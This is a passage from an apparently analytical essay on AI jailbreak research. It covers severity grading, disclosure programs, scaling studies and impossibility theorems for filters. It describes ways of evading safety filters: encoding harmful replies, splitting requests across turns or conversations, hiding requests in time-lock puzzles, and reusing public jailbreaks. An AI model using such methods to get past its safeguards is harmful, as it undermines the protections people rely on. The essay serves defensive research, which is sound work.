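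Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave object more to who does the grading. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), they point out that developers currently grade reports about their own models, often by private rules, and have an incentive to understate the severity. They still support the CJS scale, because a published rule at least lets others check the grade. They want independent experts to hear appeals and, eventually, an outside organization to do the grading.

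Resilient Cyber raises similar doubts about a scale that belongs to the companies whose models it rates. The author compares the scale with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS alone works no better than choosing at random. A severity score also doesn't account for where the model is running, so a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot gets the same score in a system that controls servers, where it is an emergency. He suggests moving the work to an open standards group, though he is a founding member of the one he thinks most suitable.

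In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale is similar in style to CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Wider agreement makes it harder for one company to invent a convenient rule after a jailbreak, but the members still share an interest in low grades.

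### From robustness to "no universal jailbreak"

The claims that developers make for their defenses have become narrower over a longer period too.

| Date | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Circuit breakers stop harmful text, whatever the prompt | Any kind of prompt that reliably produces harmful text |
| January 2025 | The first Constitutional Classifiers resist universal jailbreaks concerning weapons of mass destruction | One technique that gets all ten test questions answered |
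| June 2026 | Known jailbreaks of Fable 5 give attackers no cyber abilities that they lacked | A jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous task beyond weaker models |

Each claim rules out less than the one above it, and the subjects have narrowed too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research or improve themselves. A model can meet a high standard in these areas and still be easy to jailbreak in others, as the UK AI Security Institute found.

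Lakatos would call the sequence degenerating if developers had narrowed their claims only because attacks succeeded. This is partly what happened, since nobody would settle for "no universal jailbreak" if "no jailbreak" were achievable. But Sharma and colleagues limited their claim to universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, a reason that did not depend on any particular attack. That reason resembles the careful student's condition, and it also implies that the limit is too generous wherever a single answer is enough to do the damage.

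A model can refuse only so many requests and stay useful, so it makes sense to concentrate refusals on a few subjects. But a company that advertises success in blocking jailbreaks about biological weapons as general robustness is claiming more than it has tested.

The narrower claims still have content, because attackers can refute them. FAR.AI searched in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but by August 3 Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported that someone had found one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Whether such a result refutes a claim depends on the definition of "universal". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners want to agree on a standard definition. A stricter definition would make their claims harder to refute, even with techniques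 that are good enough for an attacker.

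## Is the obstacle the problem itself or the way research is done?

In their 2017 essay, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that nobody knew whether defending against adversarial examples was hopeless in theory or whether researchers had just not found the best strategy yet. They compared the problem with cryptography, where the defender seems to have the advantage because anyone can send a message that an attacker cannot read. They also compared it with war, where the attacker seems to have the advantage because building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can withstand one.

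If no defense of a certain kind can work, researchers should give up the hard core behind it, because no change to the protective belt will help. If defenses fail because researchers test them badly and don't pass on what they learn, the programme could recover by fixing those practices. Since 2023 theorists have published several impossibility proofs, but each depends on premises that real defenses do not always meet.

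### Training that makes bad behavior rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, training cannot make a model safe if it only makes bad behavior rare. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, *P*₋, and a well-behaved one, *P*₊:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

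Training can make *α*, the weight of the bad source, extremely small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was more likely to produce it. If a typical sentence from the bad source is *e*^*β* times as likely to come from there as from the good one, each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of bad behavior by *e*^*β*. To make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source alone, an attacker needs at most about

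(1/*β*)(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences, where *ε* is the gap that remains. Suppose *α* is one in a billion, *β* is 5 and *ε* is 0.01. The formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. If further training makes *α* a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only one or two more.

Some common precautions increase the amount of text an attacker needs. When the developer puts instructions before the user's text, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals make good behavior more likely again. Generating *n* replies and keeping the best one adds only log *n* to the bracketed term.

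Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a copy trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad source. The model lost its good behavior after about three sentences. However, the experiment tested a personality trait rather than dangerous help.

The theorem doesn't apply if training removes a behavior completely, if the developer keeps prompts short enough, or if something controls the model's activations while it runs. It also assumes that the bad source of text stays bad whatever text comes before, which may be false of newer models. The deeper safety training that Qi and colleagues proposed trains a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, so a model trained this way may contain no source that stays harmful.

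### Judging a text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues studied filters that judge what a text means. They began with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it does something forbidden. A filter therefore cannot correctly judge every program that a chatbot might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but detecting viruses has remained hard anyway.

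Their main result also holds for texts of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it, and that the chatbot can follow any instructions for encoding its reply. Suppose the library's chatbot writes "The garden closes at six." For a reader with the right code, this could mean "The butler did it." Any innocent sentence could stand for a forbidden one in some code, so a filter that checks only the reply has to allow every reply or none.

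More than two years later, Anthropic found that attackers could beat its separate classifiers by having the model disguise its reply. It responded with a classifier that reads the request as well as the reply. Glukhov and colleagues had noted that their result on replies does not cover such filters, so they anticipated both the weakness and a way around it. Their theory deserves some credit by Lakatos's standard, but not much, because others had already beaten filters with simple disguises by 2023.

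A filter that reads whole conversations still has trouble with an attacker who collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterward. This is less dangerous when the pieces are so basic that the attacker must already know how to combine them into something harmful. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit of defenses that screen inputs, found a similar problem within single conversations. It tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harm from one turn to the next. Even with the most favorable measure of harm available, the monitor raised an alarm on only 12% of successful jailbreaks, because attackers had divided their requests so that the evidence did not build up.

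Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat jailbreak defense as a computer security problem and control who can use what, instead of trying to recognize every harmful text. In Lakatos's terms, they recommend leaving the research programme that screens text for the one that limits what a jailbroken model can do.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies want a filter to be much cheaper to run than the chatbot behind it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this can be a fatal weakness. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the remainder when

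*r*^(2^*t*)

is divided by *n*. A solver has to square *r* again and again, *t* times, keeping the remainder at each step. The setter knows the two primes and can take a shortcut.

For example, let *n* be 77 (7 × 11), *r* be 2 and *t* be 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter divides the exponent, 1,024, by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 at once. With very large primes and a very large *t*, the setter still finishes quickly but the solver may need hours, and extra computers don't help because each squaring depends on the one before.

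Ball and colleagues showed that such a puzzle can hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The proof shows only that some models have this weakness. The model in the proof looks for puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that a similar gap in resources leaves filters on commercial chatbots open to attack.

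Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about filters on replies, which holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. The theorem applies only when the harm is itself too hard to compute, and their example is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients. They point out that when harm is easy to recognize, a filter on replies is easy to build. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to the easy case.

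Both theorems concern filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from the model's internals, which Anthropic's probes already read. These results are therefore better seen as a reason to change how developers screen than to stop screening.

### Two theorems from 2026

In April 2026, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, published a proof about defenses that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. A rewriter cannot do all of the following:

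- treat similar prompts similarly, without sudden jumps
- leave safe prompts unchanged
- make every prompt safe

Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, danger rises steadily along it, and everything below 0.5 is safe. The rewriter has to leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because its output cannot jump between nearby prompts, it also leaves 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold. A computer has checked the full proof, which covers far more complicated spaces of prompts.

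A single prompt exactly on the threshold poses little danger. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply past the threshold. They mapped how GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, responded to 82 kinds of prompt and calculated what several rewriters would do. With one smooth rewriter, three kinds remained unsafe as the theorem predicted, and so did 65 others about which it made no prediction. A rewriter with enough freedom to jump left none unsafe. The theorem doesn't cover training, filters on replies or classifiers that reject prompts, so it has little bearing on the strongest commercial defenses.

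Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, considered prompt injection. Most language models process a developer's instructions and outside text together, in the same internal form. Pant and colleagues compare this with computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, which is what made memory-corruption attacks possible. When trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from their internal form is

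½(1 − *TV*),

where *TV* is 0 if the two kinds look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If *TV* is 0.98, the best possible error rate is 1%.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no defense inside a model that processes instructions and data together can guarantee perfect protection. Their argument depends on instructions and data having overlapping representations in the model. Single words do overlap, since "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. But Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the overlap persists deeper in the network, where the model has combined each word with its context. They also exempt systems that process instructions and data separately, or that leave decisions to outside software, as CaMeL does. The theorem therefore supports the programme that limits what a fooled model can do.

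### When both sides get more computing power

These proofs are mostly about whether a successful attack exists, but a defender may be satisfied if finding one takes too much effort. In a FAR.AI study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how that effort changes. They attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, and had trained most of these models as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam.

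Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Adversarial training helped at every size, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But the attacker kept the advantage, because each time the defender doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double their own. For example, if the attacker's computing power needs to grow only as the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses a hundred times as much forces the attacker to use only ten times as much.

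As models grew, attacks required more compute relative to defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that prediction extrapolates well beyond the models they tested and assumes that attackers keep using similar attacks. Howe and colleagues trained models against attacks that place a string of characters at the end of a text. Larger models then also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

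*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Breaking larger models took up to 20 times as much computing power with one automated attack, but only 2.8 times as much with another. Attacks succeeded about as often at every size.

None of this shows that defense is hopeless. Howe and colleagues studied only one defense, adversarial training, and left out safety classifiers. They also ran a new search for each text, so an attacker's total compute would grow with the number of texts, while the developer trains the model only once. A universal jailbreak removes the defender's advantage because people can reuse it with almost no additional compute.

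### Carlini's three causes since 2020

In his 2020 essay, Carlini blamed the steady supply of broken defenses on the way people do research. He named three causes: evaluating a defense is difficult, too few reviewers know how to check an evaluation, and authors gain nothing by breaking their own work.

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made evaluation even harder. Part of the difficulty is that no number of passed tests can prove a system secure, and better research habits cannot change that. Herley described this limit, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the same point in formal terms.

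Habits do explain why designers keep reusing fixed sets of attacks. The September 2026 paper *AlcaTRAz* says that attackers would realistically know a defense is in place, but it tests only attackers who don't know. It is at least open about this, but most designers of image defenses were already doing better by 2020.

Conferences may have too few expert reviewers. Carlini reported that each of the three leading machine learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers. If a conference received 75, assigned each to three reviewers at random, and half of its reviewers could recognize a weak test, about nine papers would get no reviewer who could. There is little evidence about what has happened since. Eykholt and colleagues found far more attack papers than defense papers at two security conferences in 2023, which could mean that reviewers had become stricter about defenses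 or that fewer people were submitting them.

Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini added that reviewers also rejected good papers that claimed to work only against a limited attacker. This gave authors a reason to claim too much, and he thought nearly every paper that claimed strong results against all attackers was wrong.

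Bounties and contests correct this by paying outsiders to break the defense, and independent testers such as the UK AI Security Institute have no defense of their own to protect. The companies that use these methods most also have the strongest defenses. That supports Carlini's diagnosis, but the same companies also spent more money and changed their designs, so better testing can't be the only reason their defenses are stronger.

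Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state whether it aims to protect real systems or to advance understanding. They recommend that papers aiming to advance understanding study small, exactly defined problems. Research on image classifiers gives this recommendation some support. Researchers who agreed on a limit for pixel changes and a standard set of attacks raised the best accuracy under attack by about 31 points, though mostly through larger networks and more data.

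### Jailbreak reports that lead nowhere

Researchers cannot learn from jailbreaks that go unreported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that people who discover jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer a concrete route. To report jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a researcher must first be accepted into a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even those it has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

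Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any such programs they run. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear lawsuits, since a record of a known weakness could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they don't show that it explains why any particular company stayed silent.

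Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure program is the wrong tool. This is close to the view that the obstacle is the problem itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Research on rapid response supports their claim for close variants of a known attack, but not for unrelated attacks.

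Anthropic's new program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. The program pays nothing, and Anthropic set it up only after the government had forced the model offline.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would warn every affected company at once and publish figures on how long repairs take. Software security has had a similar center, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but it works only if companies choose to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work for organizations whose researchers look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms. Still, most of their complaints concern published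 rules that anyone can check.

The secrecy also makes it harder to judge the field. Lakatos wanted the scores of rival programmes made public, but broad nondisclosure agreements keep both failures and successful repairs out of the record.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

Some developers don't protect their models against jailbreaks that are already public. In *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI report from May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak that somebody had shared on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on every request without any changes and took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The model remained nearly as capable as usual while jailbroken.

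We can explain this without an impossibility theorem. DeepSeek could have tried the public jailbreak before release and trained the model against it. Struppek and colleagues also ran their attacks through DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have added a safety classifier. DeepSeek cannot, however, repair the copies people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI's July leaderboard suggests a similar problem at SpaceXAI and Google, whose models were jailbroken with known techniques for which defenses exist. Developers may leave out these defenses because of cost, inconvenience to users or lack of interest. In any of these cases, the resulting jailbreaks are not evidence against the research, because the defenses were not used.

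### Telling the two explanations apart

The theorems best explain why defenses fail when they have too little information or capability. A filter that checks only replies will miss a disguised harmful reply, one that checks each conversation separately will miss a harmful request split across several, and one much weaker than the model will miss content that the model can decode. More careful testing would reveal these failures sooner but would not remove them.

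Research practice explains better than the problem itself does why so many designers reported success rates near zero for attacks that later worked almost every time. It also explains why old jailbreaks keep working. The theorems on language models do not imply that the thirteen image defenses of 2020 had to fail, and adversarially trained models had kept much of their accuracy under the same kind of limit on changes to the image. The theorems also do not establish whether experts can still break the best commercial systems because of a permanent limit or because of ordinary mistakes that developers will fix. Either could be the cause.

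The theorems give researchers good reason to drop some assumptions, such as that a small filter reading only prompts can be enough. They don't yet give reason to abandon screening altogether, because they don't rule out classifiers that read the whole exchange along with the model's activations. None of the proofs undermines the assumption that someone will always fool the model.

Better practice would also make it easier to see which explanation is right. Suppose a conference accepted 40 plans for defenses each year before anyone knew the results, half for defenses that meet the premises of an impossibility theorem and half for defenses that don't. The conference would pay independent attackers a fixed amount to break each defense and would publish every outcome, so designers would no longer lose a paper by finding a flaw. The two explanations predict different results for this experiment.

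| Kind of defense | If the problem is the main obstacle | If practice is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the premises of an impossibility theorem | Almost none survive, even after years of good testing | More survive each year, as designers learn from published failures |
| Falls outside those premises | Clearly more survive from the first year | About as many survive at first as in the other group, and both improve |

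Twenty defenses of each kind would be enough to detect a large change. If the true survival rate had risen to 30%, the chance of seeing at most one survivor among 20 would be less than 1%. The attackers would also have to retry the first year's defenses every year, because they too would learn from the published results.
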